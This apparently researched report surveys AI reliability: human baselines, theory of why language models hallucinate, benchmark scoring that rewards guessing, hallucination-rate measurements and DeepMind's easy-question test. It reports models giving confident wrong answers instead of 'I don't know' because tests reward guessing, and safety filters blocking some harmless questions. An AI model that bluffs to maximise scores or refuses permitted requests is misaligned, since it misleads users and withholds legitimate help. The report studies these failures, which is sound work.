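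Even so, the method probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Graders ranked the human answer above those of all six models 74% of the time, compared with 14% expected by chance. The graders had not written the answers, but they also had the checklists, which may have influenced their rankings. The experts were probably better at noticing requirements that the question didn't mention, though by less than the gap between 92% and 57% suggests.

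### What a fair human baseline needs

A human baseline can favor either models or people, even when it is described as fully as the STREAM reporting standard requires. The human baselines in DiagnosticIQ and EuroExec have opposite faults.

A reliable comparison needs enough people and enough tasks. DiagnosticIQ tested nine people, whose scores varied so much that the true average for practitioners like them could be anywhere from about 35% to 55%. Comparing the best model with the best person doesn't solve this, because 29 models have more chances of a lucky score than nine people. EuroExec had many more experts, but human answers for only 33 of its 413 questions. The models' scores in the table cover all 413, so they aren't directly comparable with the human scores.

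The people in the comparison should also be those who would otherwise do the work. The DiagnosticIQ practitioners had experience of monitoring or operating equipment, but none had the professional certifications of the engineers who wrote the rules. The best score among them came from someone who claimed only basic familiarity with the field. De Silva and colleagues say only that the top models outperform practitioners like these, not certified specialists. The EuroExec experts were well suited to writing good answers, but each answered a question based on their own first-hand experience, an advantage that an executive facing a new problem wouldn't have.

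Participants need a reason to try hard. The DiagnosticIQ practitioners volunteered for an anonymous online survey and answered all 40 questions in one sitting. One of them scored 25%, the score expected from guessing. The EuroExec experts received a monthly stipend and knew that colleagues would grade their answers, so they probably took more care.

It is hard to define equal tools for people and models. In DiagnosticIQ, neither the practitioners nor the models could look anything up. This probably hurt the practitioners more, since a technician at work can open the manual, while a model may have learned much of its contents in training. This difference can be large. Astra solved 46 of the 50 physics problems without web search, although Chandra and colleagues say that a person could not attempt one problem in the set without first reading the paper that explains its notation.

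Test rules that look neutral can also lower a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard test (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, which keeps the model's earlier reasoning available between moves. With that software, it also used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. Letting the model keep its reasoning seems fair, because human players remember theirs, but someone who uses the model without that software will get results closer to the lower score.

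Finally, the people taking the test should not be the ones who wrote the answer key. In EuroExec they were, which raised their score. In DiagnosticIQ the key came from specialists with a different background, which may have lowered the practitioners' scores. A fairer baseline would probably narrow the gap in both studies, because certified engineers would score above 45% on the maintenance questions and executives who hadn't seen the checklists would score below 92% on the business ones.

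### Which features of a task matter

The studies only partly support the idea that models err less than people on tasks with checkable answers and more on tasks that call for judgment.

| | Is there a known right answer? | Do the instructions cover what is required? | Who did better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheoPhysEval | Yes | Yes | Best model at least matched the experts' own solutions |
| DiagnosticIQ | Yes | Yes | Best models |
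| GDPval | No | Mostly | Best models |
| Perrett and colleagues | Yes, but hidden from entrants | Yes | Experts |
| EuroExec | No | No, by design | Experts |

GDPval is the first exception. There is no single correct slide deck or legal memo, yet graders usually rated the models' work at least as highly as the professionals'. But GDPval's tasks are well specified, as Epoch AI notes, and so are the physics and maintenance questions. The person who wrote the task has already decided what is needed, which is often a large part of a professional's job. In EuroExec, the models had to work out what was needed themselves, and they lost most of their points doing this.

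The statistics competition is the other exception, because its instructions were complete and the right answers existed. But neither the statisticians nor the model could check their estimates against those answers while they worked. A physicist's agent can often check a calculation by running it a second way. A program written for unseen data can produce nonsense with no sign to its author that anything is wrong, and the statisticians seem to have been better at anticipating that. The model's age may also explain part of the difference. Codex 5.2 is several generations older than GPT-6 Astra, and the study doesn't show how Astra would have done.

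The models' age can't explain the whole pattern, though. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did well on the maintenance questions, while the newer Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 fell short on the business ones. This is partly because the models were compared with practitioners without specialist qualifications on the maintenance questions, and with experts who knew the marking scheme on the business ones. But that doesn't explain GDPval, where the models did well against people with an average of 14 years' experience.

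Missing or unreliable information probably matters too. In all of the EuroExec questions, the facts given are to be taken as true and complete. Arnal and colleagues point out that managers often have to work with poor data, and that models in healthcare are known to have trouble with information that is missing, uncertain or wrong. If so, tests with clean information may make models look better than they would be on a ward, where a patient's notes can be out of date.

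Chandra and colleagues describe a similar limit in physics. A research calculation comes late in a project, after someone has chosen a question worth asking and turned it into something that can be calculated. Their impression, based on experience rather than measurement, is that current agents are poor at dropping a problem that has turned out to be too hard and finding an easier one that is still interesting.

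Researchers could test whether the models' errors come from missing context or weak judgment by adding the unstated requirements, such as the duty to involve a works council, to the EuroExec questions without saying how to weigh them. If the models then scored as well as experts who hadn't seen the checklists, their main fault would be failing to notice what a question leaves out, and users could correct much of that by writing fuller instructions. If the models still scored lower, fuller instructions wouldn't be enough, and a person would have to review the decision itself.

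## How often do models state falsehoods, and is there a floor?

Models also go wrong when they lack a fact, because they often give a false answer instead of "I don't know." Claude Fable 5.2 had the best overall score on a hard test of factual knowledge in late 2026, but about 12% of its responses were false, judging by the scores in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech have proved that some false statements are unavoidable in models fresh from the first stage of training. That floor doesn't apply to finished models, which can decline to answer or look the fact up.

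### Why true training text can produce false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

Kalai and colleagues show that a model would produce falsehoods even if everything in its training text were true, so mistakes in that text cannot be the only explanation. Their argument is about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The resulting base model assigns a probability to every possible statement and produces each statement with that probability.

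The argument links producing true statements to recognizing them. Imagine a test that mixes true statements with an equal number of false ones picked at random. A base model can sort them without further training. It counts a statement as true if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements, and as false otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model that sorts badly must also produce falsehoods:

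error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

- The error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false.
- The sorting error is the share of statements in the test that the model puts in the wrong group.
- |V| is the number of valid statements, so |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right.
- δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between how often the model produces statements above the cutoff and how often those statements occur in the source, meaning the whole body of text from which the training text is a sample.

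In the proof, if the model rates a false statement above the cutoff, it produces that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, but the statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, because the |E| false statements share half of it equally. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the sorting error.

The other possibility is that the model rates true statements below the cutoff. A calibrated model produces low-rated statements as often as they occur in the source. Each true statement among them has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they contribute a probability of at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the low-rated output is false.

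To illustrate the formula, suppose Nora Quill was born on 12 March, but her birthday appears nowhere in the training text. One date is true and 364 are false. The model has no evidence for any particular date, so it gives each a probability of 1/365. This is below the cutoff of 1/364, so it sorts every date as false. Its only mistake is on the true date, which makes up half the test, so the sorting error is 50%. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is 0. The formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

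The bound is only useful if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If a model produced statements to which it assigns high probability too often or too rarely, scaling all their probabilities up or down together would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such adjustments. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but that later training made its calibration worse.

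### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn spelling and grammar from patterns, but it can't work out Nora Quill's birthday from other facts about her. The share of false statements therefore depends on how often a model has to deal with such facts when its training text left them out. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how often this happens. In a random sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the probability that the next item will be new.

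Suppose a model trains on 100 million true statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 80 million are about celebrities whose birthdays appear many times. Each of the other 20 million is the only mention of someone's birthday, perhaps in an obituary. Since 20% of the statements are single mentions, about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays are not in the training data. A calibrated base model makes statements about such people just as often, and it has to guess their birthdays.

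The model may remember all 20 million single mentions perfectly. They matter because they indicate how many other birthdays the training text missed.

Kalai and colleagues extended this result in 2025 to cover models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is at least

s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of single mentions, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question. For the invented birthdays, this is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or 18%, if the model is perfectly calibrated. They also prove that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate of about 20.1% or less here, so the bound leaves little room for improvement. The third term allows for chance, and it shrinks as the training text grows. With only 1,000 statements it would exceed 100%, and the bound would be useless.

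Adding more "I don't know" replies to the training text doesn't solve the problem, because a base model learns from them how often people say they don't know, rather than which questions it can't answer correctly itself.

The theory fits some of what models do. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because every capital appears many times in their training text. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the relationship between single mentions, calibration and false statements. But single mentions can't explain every error. Academic papers usually appear in several places, such as reference lists and their authors' web pages, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors may come from models representing the information poorly, since a simple database of titles would do better.

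### Is hallucination inevitable?

The bound applies only to models that remain calibrated in this sense. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question about birthdays never states a false birthday. In Nora's case the sorting error is still 50%, but the model always gives a reply that the source doesn't give, so δ rises to 1 and the bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful program that the bound also doesn't constrain. It has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and it answers "I don't know" to everything else.

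Models can also avoid some falsehoods by looking facts up. A search can supply a birthday that the training text lacked, but not one that nobody has published. Nor does it help with mistakes that don't come from missing facts, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

The theorem doesn't give an error rate for any actual model either. Calculating one would require counting the facts that appear only once in the model's training text. The 20% in the example is invented.

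Other researchers argue that every model must hallucinate. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define a hallucination as any difference between a model's output and the correct one, where some computer program could work out the correct output. They prove that no model can learn every such set of correct answers. Proofs like this use a diagonal argument. If we list all possible models and all possible questions, we can choose a correct answer to the first question that differs from the first model's answer, a correct answer to the second question that differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list then gets at least one question wrong.

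This doesn't contradict Kalai and colleagues, because the two groups make different assumptions:

- For Xu and colleagues, "I don't know" is a failure whenever a correct answer exists. For Kalai and colleagues it is a valid response.
- Xu and colleagues consider models that people use as general problem solvers, for any question a computer could answer. Kalai and colleagues allow a model to answer only a limited set of questions.
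- Kalai and colleagues' floor requires calibration, while Xu and colleagues' result holds however the model was trained.

A diagonal argument also doesn't show how often a model will fail. It proves that each model gets some questions wrong, but people might almost never ask those questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) takes this position. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) instead assumes an open world, where a model keeps encountering situations that its training didn't cover. That seems closer to ordinary use, where people ask about last week's news and unpublished birthdays. But the argument applies to models that always answer, and a model that recognizes an unfamiliar question can still decline.

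Even Kalai and Vempala's floor depends on assumptions beyond calibration. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the basic version of their bound no longer sets a minimum once the training text is large enough, which might suggest that more data could solve the problem. To rule this out, Kalai and Vempala had to assume that the probabilities of the unseen facts are fairly regular.

These results mean that no model can answer every question correctly, but they don't rule out a model that avoids false answers by leaving some questions unanswered. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs of a similar trade-off by other theorists, who showed that for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or be unable to produce some valid ones.

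### How tests reward guessing

Finished models can decline to answer, but they still often guess, which Kalai and colleagues blame on the tests developers use to compare them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore earns 0.01 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to a multiple-choice exam, where a wild guess may be lucky but a blank always scores zero.

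Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might give that response less credit than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026; revised version published in *Nature*) gives the example of two OpenAI models that answered SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column shows what each model would have scored per 100 questions if a point had been deducted for each wrong answer.

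| | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score with a 1-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.08 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking. When the instructions told both models that only correct answers counted and to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini did not have less knowledge than o4-mini.

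Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in each question, along with an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence is above a threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only if p is greater than t.

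At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2 in the 2025 version is a misprint.) A model with an 80% chance of being right should answer, because it gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points on average. With a 60% chance it would lose 0.6 points, and at 75% it would break even. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point, and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and the American SAT used to have them. The proposal is new in telling the model about the penalty, and in doing so in the main tests that developers compete on rather than in separate hallucination tests. It also lets the threshold vary with the stakes, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator.

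To test whether such scoring would favor more careful models, Kalai and colleagues added a simple safeguard to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, the first answer counted; if not, the model abstained. The safeguard reduced wrong answers but also lowered all four models' accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With a stated penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised every model's average score, from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5.

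The experiment supports the claim that scoring affects which models look best. It doesn't show how much hallucination would fall if developers changed their tests, because Kalai and colleagues only scored existing models. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but they still guessed too often. Without the safeguard, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering. The safeguard would have caught DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays, but not a systematic error, such as a wrong date that a model gives every time.

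Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people using a chatbot rarely state a confidence threshold. A model that handles stated penalties well would still have to estimate how much a mistake matters in an ordinary conversation.

### What a "hallucination rate" measures

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a test in November 2025 that penalizes wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions, which models answer without tools such as web search. A correct answer adds a point, a wrong answer takes one away, and declining to answer leaves the score unchanged, so answering raises a model's expected score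 only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The net score runs from −100 to 100.

The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread as the share of all responses that are false. Artificial Analysis defines it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. At its highest setting, Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67. The difference means that about 12% of its responses were wrong, which leaves about 9% that were partial or missing. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12/21, or 57%, which is almost five times the share of its responses that were wrong.

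A low hallucination rate can be just as misleading. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had one of the lowest rates in an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking, at 1%. A model can achieve such a rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer, even if it can answer very few, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

### How the rates have changed since 2025

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that when the test came out, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and even the best were right only slightly more often than wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, which the announcement lists as both 26% and 28%. The rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were over three times as high. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro soon had the highest net score, 13.

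The highest accuracy has since risen to 57%, when GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, according to Artificial Analysis, and to 65% after the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The current version is harder because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, but Fable 5.2 did better on it than Fable 5 did on the original. The last three columns can be calculated from the accuracy and the net score.

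| | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (original test) | 65% | 22% | 13% | about 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (version 1.1) | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |

The share of wrong answers fell by almost half, while the hallucination rate changed little. Fable makes fewer false statements mainly because it can answer more questions correctly. When it can't, it still usually gives a wrong answer instead of declining. Artificial Analysis (2026) had already attributed Fable 5's lead to its accuracy rather than to a low hallucination rate. Other models now guess more often. Claude Opus 5 had a better net score than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

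Two of Google's models show that a high hallucination rate is avoidable. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon each have a rate of 4%, so at most about 4% of their responses to the whole test can be false. They avoid falsehoods in the way Kalai and colleagues describe, but they also give fewer correct answers. Neither model is among the top three results by net score, so neither can have answered more than about two-thirds of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for Fable 5.2.

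Which kind of model is better depends on how much harm a false answer does. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, Fable 5.2 would lose about 36 of its 79 points, while each Gemini model would lose at most about 12 of its own. Fable 5.2 is likely to be more useful to someone who checks every answer, and the Gemini models may be safer for someone who doesn't.

Artificial Analysis now includes the test in its main ranking, where accuracy on it counts for 10% of the total score and avoiding hallucination for 5%. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, though raising accuracy by a point still improves a model's score more than lowering its hallucination rate by a point.

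### Chatbots that change their answers

AA-Omniscience uses difficult specialist questions, so its rates don't show how often a chatbot misinforms someone about everyday matters. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, studied this in 2026 in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Staff put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks, then graded repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Some questions were simple and factual, while others covered contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The graders looked at accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, whether the information was up to date, consistency, and balance on political questions.

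The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately and reliably, and none repeated the central false claims that circulate about the more sensitive subjects. But some presented outdated information as current or missed a change in policy, which matters when people ask about their rights or benefits.

Several also gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. For instance, many adults in England pay for prescriptions, which are free in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A chatbot that described only the English rules would mislead people elsewhere in the UK.

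In a few cases, the chatbots were clearly inconsistent, and one failed to give a coherent answer. Someone who asks only once can't tell whether they got one of a chatbot's better answers or one of its worse ones. Asking again may reveal an inconsistent answer, but not a systematic error such as an outdated benefit rate.

### Comparing false statements by models and people

None of these results can confirm or refute Amodei's guess that models hallucinate less than people. Artificial Analysis lists no human score for AA-Omniscience, and Kalai and colleagues tested only models on SimpleQA.

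To compare people and models directly, researchers would tell both the same penalty for wrong answers and count those answers separately from "I don't know". Few people know much about all 42 topics in AA-Omniscience, so most participants would answer far fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2. They could still make fewer false statements if they answered "I don't know" to most of the questions.

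## Which easy questions do the strongest models still get wrong?

Models also make mistakes on questions that need no specialist knowledge, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Researchers built a test from such questions that earlier models had got wrong, and in November 2026 the best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single attempt. Most of the remaining errors involve images, where models miscount objects or misjudge positions.

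### Errors on easy questions in older models

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023 in three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the openly developed BLOOM. The questions covered addition, anagrams, the size and location of cities, science, and practical tasks such as reformatting data. Each question had a difficulty score, the estimated percentage of people who would get it wrong.

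Larger and newer models gave more correct answers, but most of the improvement was on questions of medium or high difficulty. No LLaMA model got 60% right at the lowest difficulty level. GPT-4 was almost perfect on the easier science questions but still made mistakes on other easy tasks. Zhou and colleagues describe users who see a model add 50-digit numbers and start to treat it as a calculator. The model then fails at "Add 3913 and 92", though it may succeed if the user types "3913 + 92 =". Giving the model only simple sums therefore doesn't protect these users from errors.

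The study left out models that use tools or advanced reasoning techniques. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of similar faults in newer models, including OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, but these examples don't show how common the faults were. All these models are now well out of date.

### How Google DeepMind chose its questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of easy questions that Google DeepMind published on 24 November 2026. Its name refers to Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test of expert knowledge.

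Kelly and colleagues started with social media posts in which users showed leading models making elementary mistakes. From these and other examples, they listed 23 abilities, such as counting objects, sorting a list and reading text in an image, and wrote new questions for each. Each question had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a wrong answer from a leading model had to seem absurd. At least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also had to get the question wrong at least once in four attempts. By June 2026 they had 321 such questions.

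They then wrote four variants of each question, changing details such as names or layout while trying to keep the task equally difficult. Each variant also had to produce at least one error from a slightly larger group of models. This left 315 complete families, which Kelly and colleagues reduced in three steps:

- Four people tried the original question in each family. If fewer than three of them got it right, the whole family was out, which removed 64 families.
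- An audit removed another 115 families because of ambiguous questions or images, wrong reference answers, or variants that changed the task.
- Each remaining family lost one variant. This was a faulty one if the audit had found one, and otherwise one that models usually got right.

The finished test has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Of these families, 79 include images and 57 are text only. Kelly and colleagues published 112 questions and kept the other 432 private so that developers can't train models on them.

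One published question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front aren't steaming. The answer is four. Another shows a neon sign with letters in different colors and asks for the color of the third letter of each word. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. The other three questions in that family use different pictures of colored writing, with one about the second letter of each word, one about every vowel, and one about the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard. Models from more than one company failed the mug question and the neon sign question.

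### One attempt and sixteen attempts

Eighteen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered every question six times, without web search or code execution. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded their answers against the reference answers. Claude Fable 5.2 later reviewed the answers marked wrong and judged that only about 3% might be acceptable.

The main score is the probability that a model gets all 16 answers right when it makes four attempts at each of the four questions in a family. Kelly and colleagues estimate this from the six attempts. If a model got c of its six attempts at a question right, the share of possible sets of four attempts that contain no error is

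C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Multiplying the shares for the four questions gives the family's score. For example, suppose a model answers three of the questions correctly every time and the fourth five times out of six. The share for the fourth question is 5/15, so the family scores one-third. A single error in 24 attempts has cost the model two-thirds of the score for that family.

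These are the results for seven of the models at their highest tested reasoning effort:

| | One attempt right | All four attempts at a question right | All 16 attempts across a family right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
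| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Across all 18 models, 95% of the failures were wrong answers. Anthropic's safety filters also blocked some responses to harmless questions, and a few responses ran out of space before reaching an answer. If all the blocked or unfinished responses counted as correct, Opus 5.5 would score 67.4% in the last column and Fable 5.2 would score 76.9%.

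As with the two clerks, how far a score drops over repeated attempts depends on how concentrated the errors are. If Astra's errors had been spread randomly across the questions, its chance of getting 16 right would have been about 70% (0.978^16). Its actual score was 92.4% because it made nearly all its errors on a few questions. With four attempts at a question instead of one, its chance of at least one correct answer rose only from 97.8% to 97.9%. Its scores imply that it failed 11 of the 544 questions on all six attempts, which accounts for 66 of its 73 wrong answers.

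GPT-6.2 Sol's errors were more random. Its chance of at least one correct answer rose from 97.3% with one attempt to 98.4% with four, which is higher than Astra's. Sol can therefore solve slightly more of the questions than Astra, but less consistently.

On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the 16-attempt score came from questions that a model failed every time, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. Taking the most common of several answers would remove many of the inconsistent errors but would hardly help Astra.

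Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because the models almost always gave at least one correct answer in 16 attempts across a family of four questions. This test is lenient, since a model can pass it while failing three of the four questions every time. Astra passed it in every family but never solved 11 of the questions.

The distribution of errors within families is better evidence for their conclusion. When one of the 12 best models made any error in a family, it usually failed only one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly every time. This happened in 61% to 85% of such families, depending on the model. A model that couldn't count would probably fail all four questions in a counting family. These models can evidently count in most pictures but go wrong on particular ones.

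The scores are also rising quickly. In the Sol line, the 16-attempt score was 54.2% for GPT-5.6, 79.1% for GPT-6.1 and 86.9% for GPT-6.2. Kelly and colleagues did not use errors from these three models to qualify questions for the test, although they used answers from some of the tested models in the later audit. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google is already offering prizes for new everyday questions that current models get wrong, with entries open until 15 December.

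### Images and reasoning effort

Claude Fable 5.2 also sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73% of them to visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path in an image accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects accounted for 23%. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the sorting as a check. Both models were among those being tested, but they gave the same cause in 84% of cases, and Carbon attributed 72% of the wrong answers to visual perception.

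More than half of the counting errors were near misses, such as a count that was off by one. The models repeatedly had trouble with partly hidden objects, such as several keys bunched together on a ring.

The 73% figure mostly describes weaker models, because they made more errors. The two weakest produced a third of the wrong answers, while Astra produced about 1%. But Astra also did worse on images: its 16-attempt score was about 97% for text-only families and 89% for families with images.

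Some of the other errors resembled those people make when they read too quickly. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered version it had been given, or accepted a false premise in the question. Small models also made mistakes in simple text procedures. In 42 cases, a model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer.

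More reasoning greatly reduced errors on text but had little effect on errors on images. The table compares 16-attempt scores at low effort and at the highest effort tested.

| | Math and symbols, low effort | Math and symbols, highest effort | Vision, low effort | Vision, highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2% | 98.3% | 83.7% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57.2% | 96.0% | 84.3% | 81.7% |
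| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1% | 97.5% | 66.8% | 69.9% |

The "math and symbols" group includes tasks such as reversing a string of letters or following a rule about which words to avoid. Across the 18 models, the highest effort raised the average score by 28.5 percentage points on questions with such rules, but by only 1.9 points on counting objects. A model can check a reversed string by writing it out letter by letter, but if it has misread a picture, writing more text may only repeat the mistake. This suggests that many of these errors arise before the model starts to reason.

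The benefit of extra effort also depends on what a developer means by "low". Gemini 4 Neon scored 86.8% overall at low effort and 85.8% at its highest setting. But at low effort it wrote an average of 787 tokens of reasoning per answer, while Astra wrote 14. The companies count tokens differently, but that difference is too small to explain the gap.

### Different models fail the same variant

Models from different companies often failed the same question in a family. In families where at least three models made errors, the question with the most errors accounted for 61% of the failed attempts on average. If each model's errors had fallen on a random question in the family, the figure would have been 43%.

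The clearest example is a family of four questions about spatial reasoning. Fifteen of the 18 models failed the same question, and 78 of the 108 attempts at it were wrong. The models failed the other three questions in only 11 of 324 attempts. Someone who checked one model's answer to the commonly failed question with a second model would often get another wrong answer.

Kelly and colleagues had checked this family by hand and found that all four questions posed the same task and had clear answers. However, the human volunteers tried only the original question in each family, so nobody knows how people would do on the variants. The variant that 15 models failed may be harder only for models, or for people too.

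### How people did on the same questions

Four people tried each original question, working alone with pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. They weren't allowed calculators, web search or copy and paste, and typically took about a minute per question. On the 136 original questions in the finished test, 494 of their 544 answers were correct (90.8%). A reviewer attributed all 50 errors to the people rather than to faults in the questions.

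The four people's accuracy on all 315 candidate questions was 80.3%. Some of their mistakes resembled those that people mock in models. When a question mentioned an event that never happened, three of the four answered with the name of a real treaty. When asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, three of the four left out or added a letter.

Twelve of the 18 models scored higher on single attempts than individual people, who scored 90.8%, even though the selection of questions favored people. Astra's error rate was 2.2%, about a quarter of the human rate of 9.2%. The model scores include the variants, which people didn't try, but models did about as well on the variants as on the originals.

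The selection of questions favored people in two ways. At least one model had to get each question wrong, and Kelly and colleagues discarded a family of questions if fewer than three of the four people solved its original question. The second rule guaranteed that people would score at least 75% on the remaining questions and that a majority vote among the four would be right on every one. Testing new volunteers would give a fairer estimate of individual accuracy, and they would probably score somewhat below 90.8% on the same questions.

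Sixteen of the 18 models came out after Kelly and colleagues had finished writing the questions, which limits the effect of the first rule. But the rule kept out any question that none of the models used for selection ever got wrong, so the scores don't measure how often models fail at the easy questions people ask every day. Astra's error rate on those questions is therefore probably below 2.2%.

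The working conditions, though, made some tasks harder for people than they would be in daily life. Someone listing the capital letters in a sentence could normally use a computer to check the list. Kelly and colleagues also don't report how many people took part in total or how they were recruited, both of which the STREAM standard calls for.

### Do people and models find the same things difficult?

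People did worst on math and symbols, the group where models did best. On the 315 candidate questions, people got 76% right in that group and 84% right on vision. On the questions in the finished test, the 18 models averaged 98% on math and symbols and 83% on vision.

Kelly and colleagues made the same comparison for 19 narrower abilities and found a Spearman correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy. On this measure, 1 would mean that the abilities had the same order of difficulty for people and models, 0 would mean no relationship, and −1 would mean the reverse order. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest abilities for people and the hardest for models.

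The human and model scores in this comparison come from different sets of questions. That probably doesn't explain the reversal, because the five models used to select the questions showed the same order of difficulty across four broad groups of abilities on all 315 candidate questions. But the way the questions were written could explain part of it. An author might have to write a complicated logic question to make a good model fail, and people would also find that question hard, while a simple picture of overlapping objects may be enough to make a model miscount. The correlation could then be negative even if people and models both did well on ordinary logic questions.

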